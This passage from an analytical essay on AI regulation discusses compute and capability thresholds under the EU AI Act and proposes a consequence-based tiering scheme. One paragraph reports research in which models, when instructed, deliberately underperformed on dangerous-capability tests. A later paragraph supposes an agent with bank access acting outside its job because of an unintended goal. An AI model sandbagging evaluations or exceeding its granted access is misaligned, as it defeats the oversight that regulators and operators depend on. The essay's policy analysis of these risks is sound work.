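Being easy to explain makes a difference of less than two percentage points, which is too little to change either system's level. This is close to the opposite of a threshold that exempts computations humans fully understand, and it seems right for these two systems, because a false debt is equally harmful whichever one produces it. The reduction for precautions matters much more, because it moves both systems from Level III to Level II, where they may decide cases without a human.

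This is also a weakness of the scheme, because the department answers the questions about its own system, and one that scores just above a boundary has a strong reason to overstate its precautions. Publishing the answers helps, since outsiders can dispute them. Consulting an expert also earns credit even if the department ignores the advice, and Australian officials had legal advice against income averaging before Robodebt began. A high score would have led to a human making each final decision, but human involvement did not prevent thousands of wrongful fraud findings in Michigan.

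### Compute and capability thresholds

Millions of people may use a general-purpose model for purposes that nobody listed, so a questionnaire about one decision doesn't work for it. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. California's 2025 frontier AI law set its threshold at 10²⁶.

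Developers can estimate this number before training begins. For a typical language model,

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. With 6 trillion tokens it takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The count needs no opinion about whether anyone understands the model, and two assessors with the same records should get nearly the same answer.

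The number of training operations is only loosely related to a model's danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Developers can also stay below the threshold by stopping training at 5 trillion tokens, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or letting a model do more computing each time it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Regulators can counter some of this by counting related training runs together. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and lets a developer argue that a model above it is harmless.

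Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger it poses than its size is. Most of them appear in AI companies' own safety policies. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. This requirement applies to any model with that capability, regardless of its size.

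But test results depend on how hard the tester tries to find a model's abilities. A developer who asks a question once may miss an ability that appears when the model gets better instructions, more time or access to a search engine. Developers also have a commercial reason not to look too hard. A model's own behaviour can distort the result too. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both did so while keeping most of their performance on harmless questions. This shows that a model can have an ability despite a low score, though not that models hide abilities unprompted.

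A regulator can get some protection by using both compute and test results. It can use compute to identify early which models need testing, while that is still easy to plan for, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards are necessary. This approach misses small models that turn out to be dangerous, so regulators would also need a way to order tests of those models after release.

### Consequence sets the tier, evidence lightens the checks

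A scheme for decisions about individuals could combine Canada's order of questions with what the engineers do. It would set the tier by consequence alone. Evidence that the computation works would then let a regulator lighten particular checks, without moving the computation to a lower tier. Here is one version, with deliberately rough numbers. A computation gets 0 to 3 points in each column:

| Points | People affected per year | Worst likely error for one person | Time to put it right |
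|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 100 | Annoyance | Days |
| 1 | 100 to 9,999 | Loss of a small sum | Months |
| 2 | 10,000 to 99,999 | Loss of income, credit or a home | Years |
| 3 | 100,000 or more | Serious injury or death | Never |

If a computation scores 0 to 2 points, the organization only has to keep records and answer complaints. At 3 to 5 points, an independent reviewer also examines the purpose and legal basis, reads the code and tests the output before use. A score of 6 or more adds a pilot, followed by regular checks on a sample of real decisions. The payroll formula, in a firm with 12 employees, gets 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 point. A small lender's spreadsheet for 2,000 applicants gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A logistic regression for 200,000 applicants gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and so does a language-model agent that handles the same applications. The averaging rule gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

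Each kind of evidence then affects the checks that it actually bears on:

| Evidence | Check it can lighten | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who did not write the program finds errors planted in a copy | Reading the code | Purpose, legal basis, data, links to other programs |
| Tests of every possible input and state | Further tests of the same version | Whether the expected answers were right |
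| A proof that independent checkers accept | Reading the code | The specification and everything outside the proof |
| A long record of few failures in the same use | Size of the pilot, frequency of samples | Any new version or new use |

The averaging rule would do very well on the first row. Any competent clerk could find a planted error in a division by 26, so the inspector could skip reviewing the code. A lawyer who knew social security law would still have to see the formula, and the pilot would have to compare some of its results with people's payslips. If one person in ten had uneven earnings, a random sample of 50 people would have about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none of them.

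The two lending systems are in the same tier because a wrong refusal by either does an applicant the same harm, but the lender can offer more evidence about the regression. A statistician can show that they understand it, so the lender gets a lighter code review and may need fewer samples after some years of recorded results. The lender cannot offer a proof or complete testing for the agent, and nobody has shown that they understand it. The agent's operating record also starts again whenever the supplier updates the model. The lender therefore pays more to use the agent, which gives it a reason to choose a system people can understand, even though neither system is exempt from oversight. If the agent made fairer decisions, however, the extra cost would push lenders towards the worse system.

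The points are arbitrary. An error that took a small sum from each of 100,000 people and needed months to correct would get 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, just below the top tier, and an equally reasonable table would put it in that tier. Somebody also has to estimate the consequences in advance, and the organization that knows most about the system wants a low score. Even an honest estimate can go out of date. The payroll formula gets 1 point in one small firm, but a software company could sell the same formula to 10,000 firms. The scheme would need a rule requiring a new score when use exceeds the original estimate, and inspectors to detect when that happens. It also scores each computation separately, so two pricing rules that are harmless alone could get almost no points each and still drive each other's prices into the millions.

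The weakness is more serious for capable AI systems. The table covers only what happens if a computation does its assigned job badly. An agent with access to a bank's systems can do things outside its job, and it might do so if it has an unintended goal. The consequences would then depend on what the agent is able to do, not on the number of loan applications. A regulator could set a minimum tier for systems above a certain capability, but that brings back the problem of tests that miss abilities.

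The test may also save little time. If planting errors in a program and seeing whether someone finds them takes as long as reading the code, it saves none. It saves time only where many organizations share a program that seldom changes, or where the code is long and the evidence is quick to check, as with a machine-checked proof. The small lender, whose staff may alter its spreadsheet every few weeks, would probably get no relief.
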